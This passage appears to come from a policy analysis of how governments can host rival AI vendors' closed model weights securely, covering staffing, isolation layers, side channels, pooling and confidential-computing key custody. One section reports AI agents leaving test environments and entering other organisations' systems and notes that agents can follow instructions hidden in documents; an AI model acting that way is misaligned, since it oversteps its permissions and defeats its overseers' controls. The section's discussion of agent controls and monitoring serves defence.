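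In response, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems, and Microsoft stopped using its China-based engineers on those systems that month. Hegseth also announced an investigation and an outside audit.

The rules the department issued in September were less strict than Hegseth's statement. ProPublica reported that people from "non-adversarial countries" may still work on the systems, but their escorts must be technically qualified in whatever they supervise. Logs must record people's identities, their countries of origin and the commands. In December 2025 Congress wrote the ban into law, barring people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. The law also requires the defense secretary to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and then annually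 for three years. The Pentagon didn't answer ProPublica's questions in December about how the investigation and audit were going.

ProPublica did not report a theft of weights, and it could not establish whether any escorted engineer had ever attacked a government system. The case is better evidence about oversight. Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts to the government, but senior officials said they hadn't known about them, and a security plan the company submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. If the department didn't know who was maintaining its cloud, an AI vendor with weights there would have struggled to find out.

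The response dealt with nationality and skill, the two failings the reporting had exposed. An American engineer with a clearance and the right expertise would meet both requirements even with a job offer from a rival AI company.

### Vendor engineers in military units

Vendors' staff also work alongside government users. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the site obtained through a lawsuit. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for the company to embed engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use its system. The engineers can go to "combatant commands, service components, and theatre components", meaning the headquarters that run operations and the branches of the armed forces that serve under them.

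OpenAI had publicly described much the same arrangement, in which cleared engineers would help the government and cleared safety researchers would also be involved. The contract also specifies where the engineers may work. This doesn't mean they can access any weights, because helping an officer use ChatGPT requires a user's account and perhaps some access to the surrounding software.

An embedded engineer could still learn a good deal about a competitor. If a unit uses both ChatGPT and Grok, OpenAI's engineer may hear which one the staff prefer, what each gets wrong and what the unit wants to buy next. This information is commercially useful, and a security clearance does nothing to protect it. SpaceX would have reason to ask for limits on what the engineer may see and report back, or for equal access for its own staff.

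The public documents don't show how common such placements are. The Intercept is still waiting for the equivalent classified-network contracts from the other companies, and the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment. That section could contain the limits a competitor would want.

The department has arranged other contact with rival vendors. The original 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allowed it to brief each company on military missions and threats, and required the companies to describe how their models perform. In March 2026 OpenAI said the department planned a working group of leaders from AI companies and cloud providers. These meetings are a sensible way to discuss common problems, but the companies would need to decide beforehand which technical details not to share.

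### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software, such as running commands or editing files. To do this on a government platform, it needs an account and permissions, much as an employee does. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

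The usual checks on insiders work poorly on AI agents. An agent has no personal history for a clearance investigator to examine, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. It can act faster than a person can read its log. A host may also run hundreds of copies of one model, so a fault in the model can appear in all of them. Even an agent with no harmful aim can make a mistake or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document.

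On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and four agencies from allied countries published joint guidance advising caution with AI agents. CISA (2026) listed among the risks that agents could gain more privileges than intended and that accountability for their actions could be unclear. The agencies recommended never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

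Taken literally, this advice is hard to reconcile with the Energy Department's plan to run hundreds of agents on its science platform, including in restricted and classified environments. Officials may decide that the benefits justify the risk, but they would then need stronger controls than the guidance assumes.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed such controls in October in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argued that companies should treat frontier models, both closed and open-weight, as they treat powerful employees. He reasoned, without claiming that the models are malicious, that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, and that engineers can't yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights. A vendor's assurances therefore don't relieve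 the customer of responsibility.

Nadella concluded that controls outside the model must limit what it can access and do. He traced this to a principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He also wanted tamper-proof records that a person can read, and an "emergency brake" to let an authorised person stop a model mid-task.

Microsoft sells the cloud services in which customers would build these controls, so the argument suits its business. It is still a good argument, and it matters more here than inside an ordinary company, because an agent on a shared platform may run on one vendor's model while working near another vendor's weights.

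### What an agent should be allowed to do

Each agent should have its own identity. An agent that works through the account of the person who started it may inherit all of that person's rights, and the log may not distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. If that person administers the whole cluster, an agent running on Grok could get administrator access to ChatGPT's files. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Nadella told an audience in Sydney in November that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

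No AI agent should be able to read or copy weight files, including those of the model it runs on. This restriction hardly interferes with the agent's work, because separate software loads the weights into the chips and the agent works with the text that the model then produces.

Maintenance is harder, because an agent that looks after a cluster needs some access to the management software. The host could let the agent read fault reports and restart failed services, but reserve changes to storage, accounts, permissions and logs for people. The host could also choose a maintenance model from a company with no competitor on the platform. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the risk of mistakes.

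Approval from two AI agents shouldn't count as approval from two people when someone asks to copy a model. If both agents run the same model, they have the same weights, so a request that deceives one may well deceive the other. Nadella argued that no model should be responsible for verifying its own work. A different vendor's model would give a more independent check, but it would have to see what the first model was doing, which the first vendor may not want. Nadella also warned that when one opaque model monitors another, people can be left unable to understand either. Copying weights is rare enough that the host can have two people decide on each request.

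An agent with so few permissions may not save much work. If it has to ask a person about every step, that person will soon start approving requests without reading them. The host can reduce this problem by letting agents do harmless tasks without approval and requiring it only for changes that could expose weights or weaken a safeguard. The approver has to understand those changes. Microsoft's escorts often couldn't follow one human engineer's commands, and an agent can propose changes much faster.

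## Separating companies' models on shared hardware

Staff rules and limits on AI agents make a theft less likely, while the way a host arranges its machines helps determine how many companies lose their weights if a theft succeeds.

### Losing one model or all of them

Suppose four vendors each give the government a copy of their weights, and the host keeps each copy in its own enclave, a separately secured area with its own machines and staff. Each enclave has a 3 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year. These are made-up figures, and the calculation assumes that the enclaves fail independently. The chance that at least one vendor loses its weights is:

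1 − 0.97^4 ≈ 0.115, or 11.5 per cent

The chance that all four do is:

0.03^4 = 0.00000081, or less than one in a million

Now suppose the host puts all four models on one platform, where a single failure exposes everything, and that this failure also has a 3 per cent chance of happening. The chance of any loss falls from 11.5 to 3 per cent, but the chance of losing all four models rises from almost nothing to 3 per cent. The expected number of models lost each year is the same:

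Separate enclaves: 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 models

Shared platform: 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 models

A single vendor has a 3 per cent chance of losing its weights with or without an enclave, so on these figures it has no reason to prefer one. The government has more reason to care, because one break-in at the shared platform could give a foreign state every closed model stored there.

The two cases are unlikely to carry the same risk in practice. A host with one platform can concentrate its best security staff there, and if that cut the risk to 1 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 0.04 models. But a platform with four models is a more attractive target. Real enclaves aren't fully independent either, since they may use the same chips, software and contractors. A flaw in any of these could expose several enclaves at once.

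A government copy also adds to the risk at the vendor, which keeps its own copy. If the vendor has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a year and the government host has a 3 per cent chance, again independently, the total is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.97) = 0.0785, or 7.85 per cent

With three such hosts, the chance of a theft would be 13.3 per cent. Adding a host can therefore make a theft noticeably more likely, even if the host is more secure than the vendor.

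### The layers of isolation

A host can separate vendors at several levels, from the building down to the circuits of a single chip, and normally uses more than one level.

| Layer | What it separates | What the vendors may still share | Cost in idle hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate buildings or cages | Rooms, cabling and the people who can touch the machines | Management software and logins; with cages, also guards and power | Highest. Each vendor needs its own spare machines. |
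| Dedicated machines | Processors, memory and GPUs | Rooms, networks, storage and management software | High. One vendor's quiet machines can't help another vendor. |
| Virtual machines | Processor cores and memory | The physical machine, the software that divides it and sometimes a cache | Moderate. Reserved cores do nothing when their tenant is quiet. |
| Containers | Programs and their files | The operating system's core and the GPU driver | Low |
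| Accelerator partitioning | Computing units and memory inside one GPU | The GPU's firmware, often its driver, and some circuits | Low, though fixed partition sizes waste part of the chip |
| Separate networks and storage | Traffic and stored files | Anything the machines themselves share | Little GPU time, but extra switches and disks |

A cage is a locked metal enclosure around some of the racks in a data centre. It stops a technician who has come to repair the machines running Grok from removing a drive that holds ChatGPT. Walls and cages are the only layers that protect against this kind of theft, which matters because a frontier model can fit on a portable drive. RAND's SL4 also requires this kind of physical separation, with a room for each organisation's hardware. However, each vendor then needs enough machines for its own busiest hour, plus spares for breakdowns, and nobody else can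 use them the rest of the time.

### Dedicated machines

Cloud companies already offer machines that only one customer uses. AWS's *Host and Instance Features*, an older paper kept for reference, describes three versions. With Dedicated Instances, AWS runs a customer's virtual machines on hardware that no other customer's account is using. With a Dedicated Host, the customer can also see the physical server and choose what runs on it. With Bare Metal, the customer's software runs directly on the server. AWS says there is little or no security difference between Dedicated Instances and Dedicated Hosts. All three versions remain part of AWS's wider cloud service, including its networks and storage.

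An AWS Dedicated Instance is kept apart from other accounts, but it may share a server with other instances from the same account. If a government agency installed rival companies' models under one account, they could therefore run on the same server. Bedrock's separate vendor accounts avoid this problem, though AWS doesn't specify whether each account has its own servers.

A dedicated server may also have had a previous tenant. That tenant would have controlled the whole server and could have tampered with its firmware, the built-in software that starts it up. AWS uses a security chip to check the firmware each time a server starts. A host that moved servers between vendors would need a similar check, and would have to erase any weights left in memory and on local disks.

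### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer. A program called a hypervisor divides one physical server among several virtual machines and keeps them apart.

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes this layer in unusual detail. A side channel is an indirect clue, such as how long a task takes, that lets an observer infer something secret. To help prevent side channels, the hypervisor on AWS's standard virtual machines reserves whole processor cores and blocks of memory for one customer for as long as the virtual machine runs. Customers therefore never share the small, fast memories (caches) inside a core. Some share a larger cache that serves several cores, but they can avoid this by renting a big enough virtual machine or a server to themselves.

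Reserved cores sit idle when the customer has no work for them. AWS also sells cheaper virtual machines that take turns on the same core, and the hypervisor clears one customer's data before the next one starts. This wastes less hardware, but the protection depends on the hypervisor successfully clearing the data every time.

The hypervisor may have little to separate when a server runs one of the largest models, because a virtual machine that needs all eight of a server's GPUs will usually have the server to itself. It matters more for smaller models and for the ordinary software that supports a large model, such as request filters and programs that manage user accounts.

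AWS also uses the hypervisor layer to keep out its own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that no AWS employee or system can log in to these servers or read a customer's memory. According to slides by AWS (2026), the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and affirmed all of AWS's claims, and AWS has written the restrictions into its service terms.

But the promise covers only the server underneath the virtual machine. The customer's own administrators may still be able to access the virtual machine itself, and AWS advises customers with very sensitive data to consider blocking their access too. The same concern applies to the AWS staff who run Bedrock's vendor accounts.

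### Containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs, so that the program runs as if it had a computer to itself. Unlike virtual machines, containers on the same computer share one operating system core. They usually also share the GPU driver, the software that passes work to the chip. Engineers like containers because they start quickly and waste very little hardware. However, they are a weaker barrier than virtual machines, because a flaw in the shared software can let a program out of its container.

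The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned that a flaw in NVIDIA's software for connecting containers to GPUs could expose the host machine's files, and told users to install NVIDIA's update. SecurityWeek reported that the security firm Wiz considered the flaw particularly dangerous where customers share GPUs, because it put other customers' data and proprietary AI models at risk.

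NVIDIA had fixed the flaw in September 2024, but The Hacker News (2025) reported the following April that Trend Micro researchers had found the fix incomplete. In August 2025, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Container Toolkit and GPU Operator* (2025) listed two more flaws in the same software, with a patch available. This record is not unusual for widely used software, and installing updates promptly makes a host much safer. But patches take longer to reach an air-gapped host, so its machines may run the flawed version for longer. A host should use more than containers to separate rival vendors' closed models.

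### Partitions inside a GPU

NVIDIA's main method for dividing a GPU between tenants is Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which can split a chip into as many as seven partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature, each partition has its own computing units, share of the cache and route to memory, so heavy use of one partition can't slow the others. NVIDIA recommends MIG for jobs that don't use a GPU's full capacity.

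MIG partitions come in fixed sizes, which wastes some of the chip. NVIDIA's *Concepts* uses the A100, an older GPU, as its example. MIG treats the A100's computing units as seven slices and its memory as eight. If a host wants to split the chip evenly between two vendors, each partition gets three computing slices and four memory slices:

Computing: 3/7 + 3/7 = 6/7

Memory: 4/8 + 4/8 = 8/8

One-seventh of the computing power is then left over, with no memory to go with it. If the host instead makes seven of the smallest partitions, an eighth of the memory goes unused. The host can change a partition only when the partition is idle. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) describes how a GPU can also have enough free slices for a new partition but have them in the wrong positions to form it.

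NVIDIA also offers the Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets several programs use a GPU at once but separates them less strictly than MIG does. It protects each program's memory from the others, but the programs compete for the same caches and memory bandwidth, and an error in one can affect the rest. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) reports that engineers who put several language models on one GPU still generally prefer MPS, because MIG partitions are inflexible and often have too little memory. A host that considers only efficiency will therefore tend to choose MPS, despite its weaker separation.

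MIG doesn't completely isolate partitions from each other either. In *Behind Bars* (USENIX Security 2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs. They confirmed that one partition could not push another's data out of the cache, but found that some activity in one partition slightly changed how long certain operations took in another. They used these timing changes to identify which of several language models another partition was running and to estimate the lengths of its prompts and answers. The estimates were reliable only if the model handled one request at a time, and a busy government service would normally handle many together.

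In *PAGE404* (October 2026), Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh reported a similar leak on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a GPU to an ordinary processor. Its partitions share some counters that track memory use, and in the tested set-up the tenants also shared a driver. For one small model, the researchers estimated how much text it had processed, with an average error of about five tokens. They suggest giving each partition its own counters and isolating the driver.

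NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which makes the signal harder to read, but it gave no details of any fix for the H100 generation. AMD, which has a similar feature, planned to remind its customers of existing good practice. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it didn't consider their finding a security issue, partly because the leak is so coarse.

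NVIDIA's argument is reasonable for weights. Neither team obtained any, and the leaks reveal what a neighbour is doing rather than what is in its memory. Even when two programs cooperated in the GH200 study, they could pass only about 15,500 bits a second between partitions. At that rate, a 1-terabyte file would take 16 years to transfer. The argument is less convincing for usage data. On a classified network, the timing and size of requests could reveal that an operation is under way, and a vendor might want to know how much work the government gives its competitor.

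The findings also matter less for frontier models because they don't fit in a partition. The H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 1-terabyte model would need at least 13 whole GPUs for its weights alone. *Flex-MIG* (2025), which proposes a more flexible form of MIG, excludes large language models from its scope for this reason. A government host is more likely to use partitions for small models. It may well want more small models, since the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has proposed matching the size of the model to the job.

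### Networks and storage

Models that run on many GPUs need fast links between those GPUs. In one of NVIDIA's current racks, 72 GPUs are connected by a link called NVLink, and by default each can reach all the others. NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* guide says that the default suits most customers unless some of their work has strong security requirements. The default therefore seems unsuitable for a rack that holds two competitors' secret weights.

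An administrator can then divide the rack. *NVLink Partition Management*, from NVIDIA, gives an example with 36 GPUs on each side, where neither half can open an NVLink connection to the other. To change the division, administrators have to pause the users' work during a maintenance window, then reset the GPUs or restart the machines. The host therefore can't easily lend one vendor's half of the rack to the other for an afternoon, even if the first vendor isn't using it much that week.

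NVIDIA calls NVLink partitioning "one piece of the puzzle" and states that it doesn't isolate other networks or storage. A rack also has ordinary network connections, and its machines usually load their models from a storage system elsewhere in the building. If that system holds both vendors' files and lets one vendor's machines read the other's, dividing the GPUs doesn't protect the weights.

Separate storage should be among the cheapest improvements a host can make. The largest published models take up a terabyte or two, so a set of disks for each vendor costs very little compared with the GPUs, and leaves none of the GPUs idle. Separate networks cost more because the host has to buy and maintain extra switches and cables. In both cases, the host also has to keep track of backups, since separate storage is much less useful if every vendor's weights are backed up to the same place.

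### Shared management software

A large host uses software to set up all of these barriers. According to AWS, a central control system instructs a controller on each server to set aside cores and memory for a customer's virtual machine. NVIDIA (2025) describes a program called Fabric Manager, which runs with special privileges, configures the links between GPUs, and can switch tenants' partitions on and off. Anyone who gains control of programs like these may be able to remove a barrier without breaking through it.

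Login systems can cause the same problem. Four vendors may each have a separate locked room, but if the administrators of all four use one login service, a false account could work in every room. Maintenance tools are another common dependency. Software that installs updates needs permission to change every machine it manages, so a bad update can reach all four rooms at once without anyone entering them.

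The earlier calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the four enclaves each still have a 3 per cent chance of failing on their own, but they also share management software with a 1 per cent chance of a failure that exposes all of them. The chance that at least one vendor loses its weights hardly changes:

1 − (0.99 × 0.97^4) ≈ 0.124, or 12.4 per cent

The shared software raises the chance that all four enclaves fail from less than one in a million to about 1 per cent, a more than ten-thousandfold increase. Nearly all the protection against a total loss came from the enclaves' independence, and the shared software removes most of that protection.

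Drivers and firmware can cause trouble in the same way even when they are managed well. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that GPU partitions still depend on the same firmware and driver, so a fault in either could break isolation on every machine that uses it. A host could run different versions for different vendors, but it would have more to test and patch and would probably make more mistakes.

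Cloud companies try to limit what their management systems can do. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the components on its servers never start a connection to the control system. They wait for commands, accept only a short list of them, and check that each one is valid. This makes it much harder for someone with a management account to gain general access to the server. But the control system must still be able to start and stop customers' machines.

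Another approach is to divide the management work between the operator and the tenants. In NVIDIA's rack management software, the operator handles the basic set-up, some of it only through a special administrator's tool, while each tenant manages its own partitions. This keeps tenants away from the most powerful controls, but the operator still has authority over everyone.

A government host could go further and give each vendor's enclave its own management software, login system and update process. This would come close to the independence that the first calculation assumed. It would also need more administrators, and people with both clearances and experience of frontier models are already scarce. Four small teams may each make mistakes that one good team would have avoided. A less demanding compromise is to share the tools for harmless jobs, such as measuring temperature and power use,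 and to separate the tools that can read storage, change permissions or move a model. No operator of the government platforms described earlier has published which of these tools its vendors share.

### Dedicated or pooled machines

Most of these barriers waste some hardware, and the best evidence of how much comes from commercial clouds. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a marketplace where Alibaba's cloud company offers customers many models. About 94 per cent of the 779 models received only 1.35 per cent of the requests, yet Alibaba had reserved 17.7 per cent of its GPUs for them. Their share of the GPUs was therefore about 13 times their share of the requests. The problem was milder for popular models, but Alibaba still had to keep extra GPUs ready for sudden bursts of requests.

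The researchers built a system that pools GPUs and can switch each one between models partway through an answer. In a working service with real customers, it cut the number of GPUs used for several dozen models from 1,192 to 213, a reduction of 82 per cent.

A government host would probably save much less. The models in Alibaba's pool had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights, and the average model in its marketplace took up about 25 gigabytes. Kimi-K3's files are about 62 times as large and take far longer to load, so a host couldn't switch to a model of that size partway through someone's answer. GenAI.mil also has a few very popular models instead of hundreds that people rarely use. Its users probably send most requests during American working hours, whichever model they choose, so one vendor's machines may be busy when another vendor needs to borrow them.

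Pooling would still help a government host somewhat. Users may switch models when a better version comes out, as they did on Maven, and the machines reserved for the old model are then used less. *RouterWise* (2026) notes more generally that when each model has its own GPUs, some can be underused while others can't keep up. The Pentagon expects computing capacity to be hard to find, so officials will be reluctant to leave expensive machines idle to reassure a supplier.

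The first security objection to pooling is that a pooled machine holds several models' weights at once. Xiang and colleagues keep them in each machine's main memory so that it can switch between models quickly. *WarmServe* (Lou, Qi and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using demand forecasts to load several models' weights onto the GPUs before requests arrive. Both designs suit a company that runs all the models in the pool. If the models belong to rival vendors, though, these designs put each company's most valuable file on the same machine as its competitors'.

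Pooling also spreads each vendor's weights across more machines. Suppose a host has 90 machines and three vendors. If it gives each vendor 30 machines, a thief who breaks into one machine can find one vendor's weights, and each vendor's weights could be stolen from any of 30 machines. If it pools all 90 and lets any machine run any model, the same break-in could expose all three vendors' weights, and each vendor's weights could be stolen from any of the 90.

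Sharing hardware can also cause accidental damage. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how companies run language models, says that a faulty chip can silently corrupt the results of every tenant that uses it. The review describes a basic trade-off for cloud companies between efficient sharing and provable isolation. Hardware that encrypts memory can ease this trade-off, though it slows the machines somewhat and makes sharing more complicated.

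A host can use different arrangements for different models. It can pool any models with public weights, provided that the pool is separate from the machines holding closed models. It can also pool several versions of one vendor's model, since the vendor already has access to all of them. Pooling these models would recover some of the efficiency that Alibaba found, particularly if the government uses many small open models.

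For closed models from competing vendors, a reasonable compromise is to lend each vendor whole machines. Each machine would run one vendor's model at a time, and the host would erase it and check its firmware before giving it to another vendor. The host could reassign machines this way every few weeks as demand changes. This wouldn't clearly satisfy RAND's SL3, which rules out sharing the machines that store weights but doesn't specify whether taking turns counts as sharing. Some machines would also sit idle between moves, and if a vendor insists on permanent machines of its own, the agency will probably ask who will pay for them.

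## Encryption, keys and limits on copying the weights

Giving each vendor its own machines keeps competitors apart, but the host's administrators can still reach every machine. Encryption can stop administrators from reading the weights, but only if someone else controls the key and the decrypted weights never appear where an administrator can copy them. The second condition is harder to meet because the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model.

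### From delivery to erasure

A vendor can encrypt its weights before shipping them and send the key later by another route, so that anyone who steals the drive in transit cannot read the file. The vendor can also sign the file so that the host can check that nobody has altered it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a version of this process in which the file stays unreadable until the receiving machine has proved what software it is running.

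After delivery, the protection of the weights depends on the machine. Confidential computing (the right-hand column below) uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory during use, so the machine's operator should not be able to read it.

| Stage | Ordinary machine with an encrypted disk | Machine with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Anyone with both the file and the key can read the weights. | The same, but the key stays elsewhere until the machine passes a check. |
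| Storage | A thief who takes the disk can't read it. Administrators of the running machine usually can. | Administrators can copy the encrypted file but have no key to it. |
| Loading | The machine decrypts the weights into ordinary memory. | The machine decrypts them only inside a protected area. |
| Use | An administrator can read the weights from memory. | The hardware blocks administrators from reading the protected area. |
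| Erasure | The host has to find and erase every copy. | Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. |

Ordinary disk encryption protects the data on a drive that someone has removed or a machine that is switched off. Once the machine is running, its operating system has the key and automatically decrypts whatever an authorised program reads. Disk encryption therefore gives little protection against an administrator, who can run authorised programs and inspect the machine's memory, where the weights stay while the model is in service.

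Researchers have developed ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, which would let a model run without its weights ever being decrypted. But these methods can't yet handle the size and speed of a large model, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) on protecting models while they run.

### How confidential computing works

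The processor sets aside a protected area of memory, known as a trusted execution environment, that even the operating system can't read. It also turns off the debugging tools that would normally let an administrator watch a program at work. The vendor still needs to know that the right program is running in there before it hands over a key. The hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement showing which software it is running. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the process goes roughly like this:

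1. The host copies the encrypted weights onto the machine and starts an approved loading program in the protected area.
2. The hardware measures the software by computing a fingerprint of the loading program and of the software that started the machine. Any change to either produces a different fingerprint.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint, together with a temporary public key that the protected area has just created. This is the attestation.
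4. The key holder's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved programs.
5. If everything matches, the system locks the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The host's software passes the message along but can't open it.
6. The protected area unlocks the key, decrypts the weights and starts the model.

Confidential computing would be especially useful on a shared platform because it separates tenants from the host as well as from each other. Partitions and virtual machines only separate tenants from each other. OpenAI could release its key only to a program it had approved for ChatGPT, and SpaceX could do the same for Grok. An administrator with full rights over both machines could then stop or delete either model but couldn't read its weights.

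The arrangement depends on the loading program, which handles the decrypted weights and the users' prompts and answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that both the vendor and the host be able to read its source code. Each should also be able to build the program from that code and get an identical result, because a party that builds it alone could add something that isn't in the published code. This would help an agency that is worried about running a sealed program on a classified network, since it could read the code that handles its secrets even though it couldn't read the weights.

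NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the company's design should stop administrators of the host, storage and network from seeing weights or keys through normal controls. The design does not protect against a malicious program from the model's own developer, faulty code inside the protected area, or a compromised administrator of the system that releases keys. The host can also still switch everything off.

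### Who should hold the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the system that stores and releases keys. The most convenient is a cloud company's own key service, in the vendor's account, but the vendor then has to trust the company it wants to keep away from its weights, because that company runs the service. Anyone who took over the vendor's administrator account could also change the rules for releasing the key.

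The vendor could instead run the key system on its own machine elsewhere. This removes the cloud company's control, but the vendor has to build a secure key system, check attestations correctly and protect a connection over an outside network. The third option is to create and keep the key inside the protected area. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but it is difficult on some current hardware because the protected area has no permanent storage.

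For a government deployment, the choice of key holder also determines who can stop the model:

| Key holder | Can the host decrypt the weights alone? | Can the vendor prevent a restart? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Not through normal controls | Yes, by withholding the key |
| Host | Yes | No |
| Both, with each holding part of the key | Not through normal controls | Yes, by withholding its part |

If the host holds the key, encryption protects the vendor from outsiders and junior staff, but not from the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that giving the key to anyone but the model's owner breaks the promise of confidentiality if only software rules restrict the key's use.

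The weights are best protected if the vendor holds the decryption key, but the Defense Department has strong reasons to reject that arrangement. A running model's weights are already decrypted, but the model may need the key again after a power cut or an update, and the vendor could refuse to release it. This would give the vendor something close to the "operational veto" that Emil Michael accused Anthropic of wanting. Anthropic told the courts that it had no remote kill switch, which it could hardly have said if Claude needed a key from its servers whenever it restarted.

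Joint custody is a possible compromise. The parties could split the key into three parts, any two of which would reconstruct it, and give one each to the vendor, the agency and an independent custodian. The agency and the custodian could then keep the model running if the vendor refused to help, but the agency couldn't decrypt the weights alone. The parts would have to be combined only inside the protected area, since anyone who combined two of them elsewhere would have the whole key. The vendor would also have to believe that the custodian was independent, which it might not if the custodian were another government agency.

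Whoever holds the key should log each time they release it. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest disconnecting the key system except when a machine needs to load the weights. This works better for a model that stays in memory for months than for one that a host moves between machines every day.

### Keys behind an air gap

An air-gapped machine can't contact the vendor's key system or an online attestation service. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the AI company's encrypted hosting product as relying on one such service, from Intel. The host therefore needs a key system and an attestation checker inside the air gap, and its own staff will probably run them. A vendor could supply the key in a sealed device, but it would still have to trust the people with physical access to the device.

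Revoking a program's approval is harder when the key system is air-gapped. If the vendor discovers a flaw in the loading program and withdraws its approval, a connected key system can refuse the old version within minutes, but an air-gapped one will keep accepting it until someone carries in a new list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that retired programs must lose access to the key, especially those retired because of a flaw, since an attacker could otherwise use the old version.

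The vendor could make each approval expire after, say, 90 days. An outdated program would then stop working even if nobody delivered the new list, but so would a good one if the courier was late. A military user might reasonably accept some risk to the vendor's weights to avoid losing the model during an operation. Longer approvals make such a loss less likely but let programs with known flaws run for longer.

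The vendor also cannot see the checks as they happen. Staff could bring the key system's logs out through a controlled transfer, but the vendor would read them days or weeks later.

### Hardware support and speed

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) by Hazy Research, a Stanford research group. Protecting the GPU alone isn't enough, because the program that feeds it runs on an ordinary processor and handles the weights and prompts before they reach the GPU. Both chips therefore need protected areas, with encryption between them. AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of confidential computing, and Google offers H100 machines that combine NVIDIA's protection with Intel's, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

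Frontier models run on many GPUs, so the links between GPUs need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left those links out of their 2025 design. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt this traffic, which makes the technology much more useful for the largest models.

Early measurements suggest that confidential computing causes a fairly small loss of speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that it reduced the amount of text processed per second on the H100 by 4 to 8 per cent. The loss shrank when the machine handled longer inputs or more requests together, as a busy government service would.

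Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with the protection on and off. It cost about 1 to 3 per cent when they had configured the software well, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. For a service that needs 100 unprotected machines, this works out at:

Well configured: 100 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 103 machines, at the upper end of the range

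Standard software: 100 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 143 machines, to 100 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 167 machines

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, Confidential.ai, so they have a commercial interest in reporting a small performance loss. Their less favorable figure may be the better guide for a government host with few engineers experienced with frontier models. Much of the loss comes from a fixed delay each time the processor sends work to the GPU, and from encrypting traffic between GPUs. The protection doesn't slow the GPU's own calculations or reduce its usable memory.

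The protection also slows switching between models, according to earlier work by Martinez Ibarra and colleagues cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The delay would hardly matter to a host that gives each vendor its own machines, but it would reduce the savings from a shared pool.

Companies have begun to design products for running models in customers' own buildings. In a published reference design, NVIDIA proposes that the model's developer keep exclusive control of the weights on a customer's hardware, while the customer controls which data goes in and where the answers go. This is close to what a vendor would want from a government laboratory. But a laboratory can own GPUs that have this feature without having turned it on, so a vendor would have to ask whether the laboratory uses it.

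### Physical access to the machine

Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections. *TEE.fail*, a paper from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix, described extracting secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with confidential computing turned on. SecurityWeek reported that the work also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because their protection relies on the processor's. Two other projects that year had found similar weaknesses in servers with an older type of memory.

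Intel and AMD published advisories, but according to SC Media neither planned a fix. NVIDIA's threat model already excluded physical attacks. Cohere likewise warns customers in its *Security Model* that attacks requiring deep physical access remain a risk.

The manufacturers' position is easier to accept in a commercial data centre, where guards keep strangers out and the cloud company would lose customers if its own staff attacked the machines. On a government site, the host owns the building, employs the guards and decides who may open a server. The vendor wants encryption to stop the host from reading the weights, but the host has the best physical access to the servers.

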